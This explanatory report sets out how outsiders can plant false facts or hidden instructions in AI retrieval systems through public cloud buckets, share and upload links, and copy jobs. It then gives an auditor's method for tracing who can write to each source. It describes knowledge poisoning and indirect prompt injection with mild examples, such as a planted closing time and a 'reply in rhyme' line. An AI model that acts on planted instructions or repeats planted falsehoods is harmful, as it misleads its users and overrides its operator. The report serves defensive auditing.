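# Public Cloud Storage and Shared Documents as Routes for Planting Content in AI Retrieval Systems

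## How outside documents reach an AI assistant's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection when a user asks an AI assistant a question, and the assistant's language model answers from those passages. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a research team at Facebook in 2020. RAG reduces two weaknesses of language models, which lack information newer than their training data and sometimes give fluent but false answers. With RAG, a shop can put this week's price list in a folder and have its assistant quote from it the same day, without retraining the model.

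The documents an AI assistant retrieves come from sources such as cloud storage buckets, shared drive folders, wikis and files that a partner publishes. A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service (Microsoft's Azure calls it a container). An organisation typically connects a source once, and software then collects documents from it. Anyone who can write to the source can therefore supply text to the model. That person may be an outsider, meaning someone who has no account on the AI application and doesn't work for the organisation that runs it. A planted document is a file that an outsider places or alters in a source so that the software will collect it.

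### One file, from bucket to answer

In an invented example, a city library runs an assistant for its visitors. Staff keep the library's rules and timetables in a cloud storage bucket, where local clubs also put their event leaflets. On Monday morning, a staff member adds a file with the new opening hours to the bucket.

New documents don't reach the system until a connector runs. This program reads a source, on a schedule or when something changes, and passes its documents on. In the RAG product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each run picks up whatever was added or changed since the last one, and AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* explains how to make an upload start a run automatically. The managed version, which AWS now recommends, has connectors for Amazon S3 buckets, SharePoint, Confluence, Google Drive, OneDrive and web pages, plus a custom one, according to AWS's *Build a managed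 knowledge base*. No one has to look at a file along the way, though AWS mentions manual review as an optional step that customers can add.

A parser then extracts the text. Its output can differ from what a human reader sees on the page, which is how hidden text works. Next, a splitter cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system will later retrieve one by one. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, large chunks scatter the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. Splitting can also separate a paragraph from the letterhead, signature and folder name that help a human reader judge how far to trust it. The system keeps a link from each chunk to its original file, as AWS's *How it works* describes, but that link does not identify the person who wrote the file.

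An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists are long; AWS's managed product, for example, accepts custom embedding models that produce 1,024 numbers per vector. The chunks and their vectors go into the index, the searchable store behind the assistant. Ingestion is the whole process from the file's arrival in the bucket to its appearance in the index.

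On Friday a visitor asks when the library closes. The system converts the question into a vector too, compares it with the vectors in the index and takes the k closest chunks, where k is a small number the builders choose. Often a second model, called a reranker, re-sorts these chunks more carefully. The system pastes the top-ranked chunks into the prompt next to the visitor's question, and the language model writes its answer from both.

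### How the retriever chooses

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of attacks on such systems, write the score of a text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the embedding models for questions and for texts (they may be the same model), and Sim measures how alike two vectors are. A common choice is cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

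Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns closing times and the second for how much it concerns the library. The question "When does the library close on Fridays?" gets the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. The index holds three chunks.

| Chunk | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The library is open until 6 pm on Fridays. | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
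| The canteen closes at 2 pm. | (5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| The library holds 40,000 books. | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

With k = 2, the model receives the opening-hours and canteen chunks and correctly answers 6 pm. Someone then adds a leaflet to the bucket. It says the library shuts at 3 pm on Fridays, and its chunk gets the vector (12, 5), which scores 63/65, or 0.97. The leaflet's chunk ranks first and displaces the canteen chunk, so the model receives two contradictory closing times. The score does not depend on who wrote a chunk, which bucket it came from, or whether it is true.

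### Three conditions for a planted document

For the leaflet to change an answer, three things have to happen:

1. The file gets into a source, and the connector ingests it.
2. The retriever puts one of its chunks among the top k for a question that somebody asks.
3. The model acts on that chunk, by repeating its claim or following its instruction.

For a given question, the chance of success is the product

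$$P(\text{ingested}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{ingested}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

and a zero anywhere makes the whole thing zero.

Research has concentrated on the second and third factors. Zou and colleagues derive a "retrieval condition" and a "generation condition", which Mu and colleagues restate in their survey, but they assume that the attacker can get a few texts into the collection. *ShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences, makes the same assumption and justifies it by citing "open or weakly governed knowledge sources". That is reasonable for a laboratory study, but in a particular organisation an auditor can check permissions and links to find out whether an outsider can get a file in.

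In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues call the second condition the hardest step. They observe that planted instructions seldom turn up in response to natural questions unless someone has tuned them for retrieval. The library leaflet was easy to retrieve because it was about exactly what the visitor asked and the index was tiny. The difficulty is not a reliable safeguard, though, because the same researchers built a way past it.

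For the third condition, Zou and colleagues require that the model give the attacker's answer when the planted text is its only context. In practice, the model usually receives genuine chunks as well, and the outcome depends on the model and on what those chunks contain. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes a demonstration about a person's favourite book in which text inserted into the retrieval database overrode the legitimate record, and the model returned the title the attacker had chosen.

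### Why a check on the user's question does not help

Many assistants filter what the user types to catch attempts at manipulation, but this filter doesn't check documents that enter the system by another route. If a visitor asks about Friday's closing time, for example, the filter correctly passes the question, and the assistant may then answer from a leaflet that someone planted days earlier.

AWS's filters, sold under the name Guardrails, check the user's input and the model's response but not the references that the system retrieves, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. The check on the response might catch abuse or a leaked card number, but it would not catch a false statement planted in a document, such as "The library closes at 3 pm."

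*RAG security*, a practitioner's account by Schneider (2026), reports that security teams treat the user's question as untrusted and the retrieved text as trusted, although both end up in the same prompt. The teams approve the ingestion pipeline with little scrutiny because they regard its contents as internal data. A manipulative question normally affects the conversation it is typed into, whereas planted text can stay in place for a long time and reach many users, as *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* points out. That entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists OneDrive and Google Drive among the routes attackers can use.

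### False facts and hidden orders

An outsider may plant a document containing false statements so that the model repeats them as fact, which is called knowledge poisoning. The 3 pm leaflet is one example. Zou and colleagues give another, in which an assistant names Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, as chief executive of OpenAI. In indirect prompt injection, the outsider instead plants instructions in content that the model reads, so that it obeys them rather than its user or operator. A harmless example would be a leaflet with a line telling the assistant to reply in rhyme. A visitor who asked about Friday would get a rhyming answer, though the hour in it might still be correct.

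Injection is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Nothing in the prompt reliably marks which sentences are instructions and which are material to read. An injected instruction can also have wider effects than a planted falsehood, which misleads people about its subject. The instruction can change how the assistant behaves on other subjects, and can trigger actions if the assistant can send mail or open links.

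An auditor should treat planted instructions and planted false facts separately because they call for different checks. A filter can look for the form of an instruction, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions at a high rate with few false alarms. A false closing time appears in an ordinary sentence, so only someone who knows the real hours can tell that it is wrong.

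Sources use the term "poisoning" differently. NIST classifies knowledge base poisoning as one of several indirect prompt injection techniques, while MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and malicious instructions. Auditors who claim to have tested for "RAG poisoning" may have tested for only false information or only malicious instructions.

### Who can write without an account

NIST distinguishes the ability to query a model ("query access") from the ability to change the documents or web pages it will take in ("resource control"). Indirect prompt injection needs only resource control. The attacker is a third party who does not use the application, and the person harmed is often its legitimate user. Zou and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can neither query the model nor read the document collection. Attackers without an application account can still be in very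 different positions, and an auditor has to look for each kind separately.

The widest access setting in cloud services covers anyone on the internet. Google calls it *allUsers*, which Google Cloud's *IAM principals* defines as anyone online, signed in or not. Amazon calls it the "All Users" group, and AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* confirms that if a bucket's owner gives this group write access, people without an AWS account can upload to the bucket.

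Other settings grant access to anyone with a free general-purpose cloud account, and their names can be misleading. Amazon's "Authenticated Users" group sounds like the organisation's own staff, but it includes every AWS account in the world. Google's *allAuthenticatedUsers* includes personal Gmail accounts. Because anyone can sign up, an auditor would consider this access nearly as open as anonymous access, even though an administrator may have chosen it as the careful option.

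A person may also hold a share link or an upload link. Microsoft's OneDrive lets an employee send a "file request", and anyone with that link can upload to the chosen folder without having OneDrive, according to Microsoft's *Create a file request*. Amazon's counterpart is the presigned URL, a web address that carries a time-limited permission. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that the URL works with the credentials of whoever generated it, and AWS warns developers elsewhere that these URLs do not authenticate the person using them. Because people forward links, an organisation may not know who now has a link it sent.

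Finally, an insider is an employee, a contractor or a registered user of the application. Schneider describes a weakness that insiders could exploit in Slack's AI assistant in August 2024. A message in a public channel could carry instructions to the assistant, but the attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace. Insiders can do everything an outsider can and usually more, but organisations have other means of dealing with them, such as contracts and personal logins. The concern here is with anonymous users, holders of free accounts and holders of links. These categories depend on the access a person holds, not their history with the organisation, so a former supplier who kept an upload link is a link holder.

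### Read exposure and write exposure

Organisations already audit their cloud storage, but they may miss these openings because the audits are usually meant to prevent leaks. Powerpipe's *IAM Policy Public Access*, a ready-made set of checks for Google Cloud, gives the standard reason for looking at public access, which is that it could expose sensitive data. That reason covers read exposure, or who can see a file, but planting depends on write exposure, or who can add or change one.

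Storage services grant read and write access separately. In the older permission lists of Amazon S3, which are off by default in new buckets, READ on a bucket lets someone list its files and WRITE lets someone create new ones. An auditor looking for leaks will flag a bucket of press photographs that anyone can read but only staff can write to, even though outsiders cannot plant anything in it. OneDrive file requests create the opposite problem. Microsoft's *Enable file requests in SharePoint or OneDrive* states that people who upload through a request cannot view, edit or download anything in the folder, so an auditor who checks only what strangers can read will find nothing exposed. If a connector reads that folder, however, anyone with the link can add content to the index.

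A leak audit catches some write exposure by accident, because a check that flags every grant to *allUsers* will also flag grants of write access. Such checks are more likely to miss presigned URLs, because they inspect the bucket's policy, and creating a presigned URL doesn't require changing it.

AWS tells customers never to grant public write access to a bucket. Its longer explanation says that strangers with WRITE permission cannot overwrite or delete other people's files but can still store new ones, "for which you are billed". The bill may well be the main worry for an ordinary bucket, but if a bucket feeds an assistant, an outsider can plant a document just by adding a file, because the connector collects new files along with changed ones. The outsider does not need to read the existing files. The attacks by Zou and colleagues succeeded with only a handful of texts per question, without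 seeing the collection.

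## Listing every source and everyone who can write to it

The auditor first lists the places the indexed documents came from, because an auditor cannot check who can write to a source that nobody has listed. The auditor then compares that list with the settings and programs that feed the index, and finally traces everyone who can put a file in each place.

A hypothetical insurer has an AI assistant that answers questions from staff and customers. Its index holds 40,000 documents, which the team running the assistant describes to the auditor as policy wordings, procedures and some staff files.

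### Start from the index

The team's description may omit sources that people forgot they connected, so the auditor also checks the index, which holds what the model can retrieve today. Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases and Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Search, can both store the address of the original file with each chunk. The auditor extracts these addresses, shortens each one to its bucket or folder, and counts the documents in each location.

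The addresses in the insurer's index lead to five places: its own bucket of policy wordings (A), a shared folder of procedures (C), a repair partner's public bucket (D), a defunct vendor's bucket (E) and the staff's drives (F). The team had forgotten about D and E. There is also a bucket B, but no address in the index leads to it.

Jinno (2025), in *I checked how the metadata synchronized with Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases*, built a small knowledge base from three files and looked inside the database behind it. The search results showed each chunk's text beside the full address of its file. Jinno also ran grouping queries that counted entries by document type and department. An auditor could try the same kind of query on the source address. Each file produced one entry, so the counts matched the number of documents. A long policy wording produces many chunks, so the insurer's auditor has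 to remove duplicate addresses before counting documents.

Bedrock reserves its source fields, and customers cannot override them, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. An outsider who attaches false metadata to a file should therefore not be able to disguise which bucket the file came from.

An auditor without direct access to the database can use AWS's *ListKnowledgeBaseDocuments* request, which returns each document's address, status and time of last update, up to 1,000 documents at a time. The request must name a data source, so it is a poor way to find documents left over from a deleted source. Test questions are a weaker substitute. Each result can include the chunk's location, according to AWS's *KnowledgeBaseRetrievalResult*, but a query returns at most five results by default, and a source that none of the questions covers will not appear.

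Azure AI Search stores a file's address only if the builders created a field for it. Microsoft warns that the service otherwise extracts the address and silently discards it. According to Microsoft, the index in the usual RAG design repeats a parent identifier with every chunk. That identifier may be enough to find the file. If it isn't, the builders can add the missing field and process the documents again. Chunks whose files no longer exist will still have no address, and the auditor should list them separately.

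Google's enterprise search product, Gemini Enterprise, organises documents into data stores, so an inventory can begin with those. Its connectors create a separate store for each type of item. For example, the ticketing system Jira gets one each for issues, attachments and comments, according to Google Cloud.

Some sources never appear in an index. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* describes data federation, in which the assistant fetches information directly from the source without copying it. The auditor can find these sources only in the settings. A document planted in one of them could reach an answer as soon as the source's own search finds it, because no connector has to copy it first.

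### Compare the index with settings, schedules and code

The auditor now lists everything that can add documents to the index, starting with the connector settings. AWS's *ListDataSources* request returns the data sources of a Bedrock knowledge base. In Azure, a connector is called an indexer. Each indexer reads one container at a time, but several can fill the same index, so the auditor needs the full list, including any that the team didn't mention.

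Some sync schedules are set outside the connector settings, so a separate job may read a source marked "on demand" every night. Before Bedrock's managed product gained built-in schedules in September 2026, customers had to start each sync by hand or build their own solution, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026). One ready-made pattern, Serverless Land's *Automatic sync of Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Base using Amazon EventBridge Scheduler*, uses a separate scheduling service to start the ingestion job at regular intervals.

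Programs can also send documents straight to the index, without a bucket or folder. *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*, the security company Elastic's rule for raising alerts on changed data sources, describes this as the primary route for poisoning a Bedrock knowledge base and says that AWS does not log these direct additions by default. Elastic is concerned with attackers who have gained access to the AWS account, but a company's own program could use the same route to index text that strangers typed into a web form. Because the logs may not show these additions, the auditor has to search the code for the calls that make them.

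A central IT department may not know about every connector either. Since September 2026, employees have been able to connect SharePoint, OneDrive or Confluence to a managed knowledge base with their own sign-in, without asking an administrator for credentials (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base introduces user-managed setup*, 2026). At the insurer, an employee connected the procedures folder, C, this way.

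If an address appears in the index but not in any of the settings, jobs or code, someone may have removed the source without removing its documents from the index. AWS's *Delete a data source from your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains that Bedrock customers choose a deletion policy for each data source, and that under the "Retain" policy the indexed data remains after they delete the source. An Azure index also exists independently of the container that filled it. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that Azure's indexers pick up new and changed files automatically but track deletions only if the customer sets this up. The customer has to do so before the first run, because a policy added later does not clear out files deleted earlier. In one type of Azure storage, renaming a folder also leaves the old addresses in the index, because the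 files' timestamps do not change and so the indexer does not read them again.

The other possibility is a program or connector that the auditor has not found yet. Update times help distinguish the two. If the newest document under the address arrived last week, something is probably still adding documents there. Leftover documents need attention too, because the model can still retrieve them and the source's current permissions do not show who could write to it when the connector read it.

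A source may also appear in the settings but have no documents in the index. Its connector may have failed, a filter may exclude every file, or the assistant may query the source live. Bedrock's sync history for each data source and Azure's records of up to 50 recent runs should help the auditor find the reason. An empty source belongs in the inventory because a working connector will collect the first eligible file that appears there, whoever wrote it.

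The same five sources, A, C, D, E and F, appear in both the insurer's index and its settings. E is still in the settings because nobody removed it when the vendor closed. This match covers only the places the connectors read. The files there may have come from somewhere else, and the auditor has not yet checked for that.

### What to record for each source

Each source gets a record with seven entries:

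- its owner
- the exact path
- the identity the connector reads as
- the direct writers
- the indirect writers
- the time from write to retrieval
- whether the index keeps the original author's name

The owner should be a person or team who can change permissions. If a bucket belongs to another AWS account, the connector settings include that account's number, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, and the auditor can use it to start looking for the owner.

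The path has to be exact because a connector may read more than people assume. Azure's indexer processes every file in a container unless someone limits it to a folder or to certain file types. Google's import settings accept a single file or a pattern that matches many, including files that do not exist yet. If a bucket has a folder for public uploads, a connector that reads the whole bucket will read that folder too. A path can also look internal when the files are elsewhere. Microsoft notes that OneLake, its storage for analytics data, can contain shortcuts to Amazon or Google storage. The auditor therefore has to follow each shortcut to where the files are stored.

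How much a connector can collect depends on the account it uses. AWS's *Google Drive* describes a connector that can use either a service account (an account for a program), which can impersonate an administrator and read any user's files in the organisation, or one person's sign-in, which can read whatever that person can. In either case, the connector can crawl personal drives, shared drives and files that other people have shared with the account. An Azure indexer needs only read permission, but Microsoft's options include a connection string with full access to the storage account, so anyone who obtains that string from the configuration could write to the source.

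Direct writers are the people and programs that can add or change files in the source itself. The auditor finds them through bucket permissions and sharing settings, which need separate checks.

How soon newly written content can be retrieved depends first on how often the connector runs. AWS's *Sync a data source* gives the options for Bedrock's managed product, and AWS's *Connect to Amazon S3 for your knowledge base* covers the older version, in which customers manage the database themselves. Google Cloud's *Import from Cloud Storage* lists Google's options. In 2023, a Microsoft employee answering Khan's question, *What's the best way to run an indexer (Az Search)*, described an Azure schedule that runs every five minutes.

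| Product | Where to find the source address | When new files enter |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, managed | `_source_uri` in the index | On demand by default, or daily, weekly or monthly |
| Bedrock, customer-managed | `x-amz-bedrock-kb-source-uri` in the index | When a person or program starts an ingestion job |
| Azure AI Search, for Blob Storage | `metadata_storage_path` in the index, if the builders created the field | When someone creates or runs the indexer, or on a schedule |
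| Gemini Enterprise, for Cloud Storage | Path or pattern in the import settings | Once, or every one, three or five days |

The auditor should record the shortest likely delay, which is how quickly a planted document could reach users, and the longest, which is how long a tester must wait before trusting a result. On-demand syncing offers little protection, because an employee who syncs to publish one new price list also collects every other file added since the last sync. Actual delays can differ from the documented ones. In *Delayed Data Ingestion from Cloud Storage to Datastore*, a user of Google's product reports that no files had arrived a day after set-up, although the documentation gave about an hour for the first sync.

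The last entry concerns the document's author. AWS's Google Drive connector detects the author automatically. For files in an Amazon S3 bucket, the author's name reaches the index only if someone uploads a metadata file that contains it. Anyone who can write to the location that holds these metadata files can put any name in one, so the name is not proof of who wrote the document. Azure's standard properties for a stored file include its name, address, size and time of last change, but not its author.

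### Indirect writers

An indirect writer has no permission to write to a source but can put a file where a program will copy it into the source. The source's permission list shows the program but not the people whose files it copies.

In a common example, a customer attaches a photograph or letter to a web form, and the website's program saves it in a bucket under the program's own identity. If customers can open tickets in a ticketing system, a connector that reads attachments will read their files along with those of the support staff. A mail-to-folder rule saves messages or attachments from a mailbox into a folder, so anyone who knows the email address can add a file by sending a message. Azure's indexer accepts saved emails and treats a message and its attachments as a single document, so one entry in the inventory can contain several files from a stranger.

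In a partner sync, a program copies another organisation's files at intervals. AWS DataSync, for example, can transfer files into a bucket on a schedule from a company's own servers or another cloud provider. Everyone who can write to the partner's folder can then indirectly write to the bucket, including people the partner has forgotten about.

A job that copies files from an open bucket into a closed one is the hardest case to notice. Anyone can attach files to the insurer's public claims form, and those files go into bucket B. The claims team wanted to ask the assistant about them, so a developer wrote a nightly job that copies them into bucket A, which the connector was already reading. An auditor who checks A finds that only the policy team and one of the insurer's own jobs can write to it. The index stores A's address for the copied files, so their chunks look like policy wordings from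 a well-guarded bucket.

A security measure that AWS suggests also creates this arrangement. To filter documents before indexing, uploads go to one bucket, are converted to plain text, and are saved in a second bucket for the knowledge base to read. The conversion can remove hidden text, but the visible text still comes from whoever uploaded the file, so the auditor has to examine both buckets.

The tracing can be written as a formula. For a place $s$, which may be a bucket, a folder, a mailbox or a web form, let $D(s)$ be the people who can write to it directly, and let $C(s)$ be the places from which programs copy files into it. The full set of writers is

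$$W(s) = D(s) \cup \bigcup_{t \in C(s)} W(t)$$

The formula applies to each earlier place in turn. A's direct writers are the policy team, and the only place in $C(A)$ is B. Anyone on the internet can add files to B through the claims form, so $W(A)$ consists of the policy team and anyone on the internet. In practice, the auditor takes each program on the list of direct writers, finds out what it reads, and asks who can write there. The auditor stops tracing a route when it has no more programs to follow or leads back to a place already examined.

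Each copy also adds to the delay. A file that reaches B just after the nightly job runs waits almost a day for the next one. If it then arrives in A just after a daily sync, it waits almost another day, so the longest delay is about two days. If it arrives just before a sync instead, it could be in the index within minutes of the copy.

### The insurer's inventory

All the entries below are invented. The exact paths are left out to save space.

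| Source | Documents | Owner | Connector reads as | Direct writers | Indirect writers | Longest delay | Author in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy wordings bucket | 12,000, including 900 from B | Policy team | Service account | Policy team, nightly copy job | Anyone, through the claims form and B | 1 day, or 2 from B | No |
| B: claims form bucket | None under its own address | Claims team | Not connected | Claims form program | Anyone, through the claims form | 2 days, through A | No |
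| C: shared procedures folder | 6,000 | Operations team | One employee | Staff, others not yet checked | Not yet traced | 1 day | Yes |
| D: repair partner's public bucket | 3,000 | Repair partner | Service account | Partner's staff, others unknown | Unknown | 1 week | No |
| E: closed vendor's bucket | 400 | Unknown | Service account | Unknown | Unknown | 1 week | No |
| F: staff drives | 18,600 | Individual employees | Service account acting as an administrator | Each drive's user, others not yet checked | Not yet traced | 1 day | Yes |
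| Total | 40,000 | | | | | | |

The auditor counts the 900 documents from B once, under A, and gets their number from the copy job's log. "Unknown" is a finding because it means nobody at the insurer can rule out that an outsider has write access, whereas "not yet checked" only means the auditor has more work to do.

Judging by address alone, 3,400 documents come from storage the insurer does not control (D and E). The copy job adds 900 files from the public form, for a total of 4,300, or nearly 11% of the index. C and F hold another 24,600 documents, and the auditor may add some of these to the total after checking who else can edit the folder and the drives.

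## Checking who can write to a cloud storage bucket

A bucket's owner can check its settings to see who has write access, but has to look in several places. On Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage, a stranger may be able to write through a grant to the public, a grant to a named account, a link that carries its own permission, or a program that accepts files from anyone. Azure offers all of these except the grant to the public, because its anonymous access is read-only. All three companies have a switch that blocks public access, but it leaves the other routes open.

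The insurer's auditor starts with buckets A and B, which are on Amazon S3. The insurer owns both and can read all their settings.

### Permission lists and policies on Amazon S3

The owner of an S3 bucket can grant write access through its access control list (ACL) or its bucket policy. The ACL is the older mechanism and can hold up to 100 grants. Each statement in the bucket policy allows or denies certain actions to certain requesters. A statement can let a requester add files by naming the `PutObject` action or by using a wildcard that covers every action.

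The auditor first checks the Object Ownership setting, which determines whether the ACL matters. According to AWS, ACLs have no effect under the default setting, "Bucket owner enforced", and policies alone control access. If ACLs are still on, the auditor looks for WRITE, FULL_CONTROL and WRITE_ACP permissions. WRITE_ACP lets the holder change the list itself, so a stranger who has it can add a WRITE grant. The auditor should fetch the list with the command line or a program, because AWS says the web console combines duplicate entries.

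Disabling ACLs on an S3 bucket doesn't necessarily end the access they gave. If an ACL grants read or write access to someone outside the account, the owner has to move that grant into the bucket policy before disabling ACLs, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for disabling ACLs*. A supplier who received write access ten years ago may therefore still have it after ACLs are disabled.

Where ACLs are on, two traces can help show whether anyone has used them. S3's logs mark uploads that needed the bucket's ACL to succeed. The mark isn't proof, because S3 can also add it to an upload that the bucket policy allowed, if that upload sets permissions on the new file. According to AWS's documentation, S3 also gives all files uploaded by anonymous users the same special owner ID, which an auditor can search for in the bucket. The search is less useful after someone has switched ACLs off, because the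 bucket's owner then owns every file.

Bucket policies are harder to judge because a policy can admit many strangers without being "public" by AWS's definition. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a particular account, private network or range of internet addresses. For example, a statement that lets everyone use `PutObject` is public unless it has a condition limiting access to one private network.

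Address ranges show how far the label can mislead. AWS treats a range as public if it is broader than "/8", which means that the first 8 of an address's 32 bits are fixed. A range of exactly /8 leaves 24 bits free and contains

$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

addresses. A policy that lets all of them write would pass as non-public. The auditor should therefore read every statement that permits writing and ask who can meet its conditions.

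### What Block Public Access stops

Block Public Access is a group of four settings that override public grants. An owner can apply them to one bucket or a whole account, and a company can apply all four together across its accounts. If the settings differ between these levels, S3 enforces the strictest combination.

Two of the settings stop people from making new public grants but do nothing about grants that already exist.

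| Setting | A new public grant | A public grant already in place |
|---|---|---|
| `BlockPublicAcls` | S3 rejects it | Stays in force |
| `IgnorePublicAcls` | S3 accepts it but ignores it | S3 ignores it |
| `BlockPublicPolicy` | S3 rejects it | Stays in force |
| `RestrictPublicBuckets` | S3 accepts the policy but admits only AWS services and authorised users in the owner's account | The same restriction applies |

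Turning on only the two settings whose names begin with "Block" does not close a bucket that strangers can already write to. AWS recommends turning on all four settings for the whole account. Applying them at the account level matters because someone who can edit a bucket's policy may be able to use it to turn off that bucket's own protection.

The settings suppress public grants without deleting them, so the grants take effect again if someone later removes the block. An auditor may miss these stored grants because, when `IgnorePublicAcls` is on, a request for the bucket's ACL returns only the permissions that S3 is enforcing.

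Removing a public statement from a bucket policy can also restore another account's access. AWS gives the example of a policy with one statement that grants access to the public and another that grants it to a named outside account. While the public statement is there, `RestrictPublicBuckets` treats the whole policy as public and blocks the named account too. If the owner deletes the public statement, the policy no longer counts as public and the named account can use the bucket again. An auditor should check the remaining statements before recommending the deletion.

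AWS's IAM Access Analyzer for S3 is a good first check for write exposure because it lists buckets that are open to the public or to other AWS accounts, and reports how each bucket grants access and at what level. Owners can archive a finding to record that they meant to share the bucket. The auditor should read archived findings too, because someone may have approved the sharing years before anyone connected the bucket to an AI assistant.

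### Writing that Block Public Access leaves alone

Block Public Access still allows a grant to a named account as long as the policy contains nothing public. AWS warns that this account can pass its permissions on to its own users, so the bucket owner cannot tell which people have write access without asking the company that holds the account.

A partner can also get access through a role, a set of permissions in the owner's account that the partner's account is allowed to take on. The bucket's policy may not mention the partner, so the auditor has to check roles separately. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), a study by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that organisations had an average of 10.2 such roles for outside vendors. One in ten of these vendor integrations could take over the account or reach all its data.

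Presigned URLs, the time-limited links described earlier, are another exception. Block Public Access acts on public grants in lists and policies, but these links use their creator's credentials. If that person or program has permission to write to the bucket, an upload through the link should succeed even with all four settings on.

A presigned upload URL works for only one file name, chosen by its creator, so the holder cannot fill the bucket with documents as someone with a public WRITE grant could. But if a file with that name already exists, the upload replaces it, according to AWS's *Uploading objects with presigned URLs*. A stranger with only a WRITE grant in an ACL cannot overwrite other people's files, but one with a presigned URL for the current price list could replace it, and the connector would collect the new version under an address that staff already trust.

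The holder can also reuse the link until it expires. The creator can set a lifetime of one minute to 12 hours in the web console, or up to seven days through a program. A link stops working sooner if the credentials behind it expire or the owner revokes them. Reuse weakens any manual check because a customer can upload a harmless letter, wait for an employee to look at it, and then upload a different one under the same name.

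S3 has no list of upload links, because programs create them with their own credentials. The auditor can search the company's code for the calls that create these links and find out who receives them. Access logs also record how each request carried its signature, which helps identify uploads made through links. To limit the damage from a forwarded link, an owner can add a policy condition that rejects old signatures. AWS gives a sample policy with a ten-minute limit. Such a limit does not help if a public web page gives a new link to every visitor who asks.

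Block Public Access also has no effect on the indirect writers in the inventory, because an authorised program saves their files.

Finally, a stranger may have stolen or found an employee's access key. Block Public Access does not help here either, because S3 treats requests made with the key as the employee's. Old keys have had more time to leak, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The audit should include keys that can write to an indexed bucket.

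### A sample policy that protects only reading

Large companies often have many AWS accounts and want one rule for all of them. AWS resource control policies let them limit what anyone can do to their buckets, whatever the individual bucket policies allow.

Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, recommends such a policy and prints an example, written for Datadog's customers and other readers. Its single statement denies a request if the action is on a list and the requester is neither a member of the organisation nor an AWS service. The list has three entries:

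- `s3:GetObject`, which downloads a file
- `s3:ListBucket`, which lists the files
- `s3:GetBucket*`, which covers the actions that read a bucket's settings

Suppose a bucket policy mistakenly allows a supplier's AWS account to do anything in the bucket. If an employee of the supplier tries to download a file, S3 denies the request because the statement lists `GetObject` and the supplier is outside the organisation. If the same employee then uploads a file, the statement doesn't apply because it doesn't list `PutObject`, so the mistaken bucket policy allows the upload.

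The example prevents leaks, as it was written to do. A company that copied it to protect an AI assistant's sources would stop strangers from reading the bucket but not from planting documents in it. The auditor should check that the company's own version includes `PutObject`. It should also include the actions that change a bucket's policy or ACL, because someone who can use them can open the bucket to others.

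Adding `PutObject` will block legitimate uploads from partners, so the owner needs to find those first and make exceptions. It also won't stop uploads through presigned URLs that the company's own programs create. Those requests use the credentials of a member of the organisation, so the condition for refusal does not apply.

### Google Cloud Storage

On Google Cloud, the bucket's owner grants roles, which are bundles of permissions, to people, programs and groups. An auditor looks for any role that allows someone to create files. The Storage Object Creator role lets a person add files but not view, replace or delete them, so a check for leaks would not flag it. The Storage Object Admin role also allows replacing and deleting files.

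The most serious finding is one of these roles granted to *allUsers* or *allAuthenticatedUsers*. A role granted to a Google group covers everyone in the group, so the auditor has to find out who can join it. A bucket also inherits roles from its project and from the folders and organisation above it, and these may not appear in a list of the bucket's own grants. Older buckets may also have ACLs, unless the owner has turned on uniform bucket-level access, which disables them. Google's ACL permission for writing lets the holder replace and delete existing files, so it is more dangerous than Amazon's.

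Google's counterpart to Block Public Access is public access prevention. Tafani-Dereeper notes that owners can enforce it on a bucket, project, folder or organisation. It blocks access for *allUsers* and *allAuthenticatedUsers*, including access granted earlier. Named accounts and groups keep their roles. Signed URLs, Google's version of presigned URLs, also keep working because they rely on the permissions of the account that signed them. They can last up to seven days. As on Amazon, the auditor looks for them in the code.

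### Azure and the Microsoft research token

Azure's anonymous access lets people read files, and in some cases list them, but never write them. Its public access setting therefore does not show who can plant a document. Since November 2023, new storage accounts have blocked anonymous access by default, which reduces leaks but does not change who can write.

Outsiders write to Azure storage mainly through shared access signatures (SAS), which are tokens added to a web address. Anyone with the address can do what the token permits. The token's creator chooses the permissions, the expiry date and the scope, which can be one file, one container or the whole storage account. Many tokens are signed with an account key, a master password for all the data in the account. Anyone with the key can create tokens, and Azure keeps no record of them.

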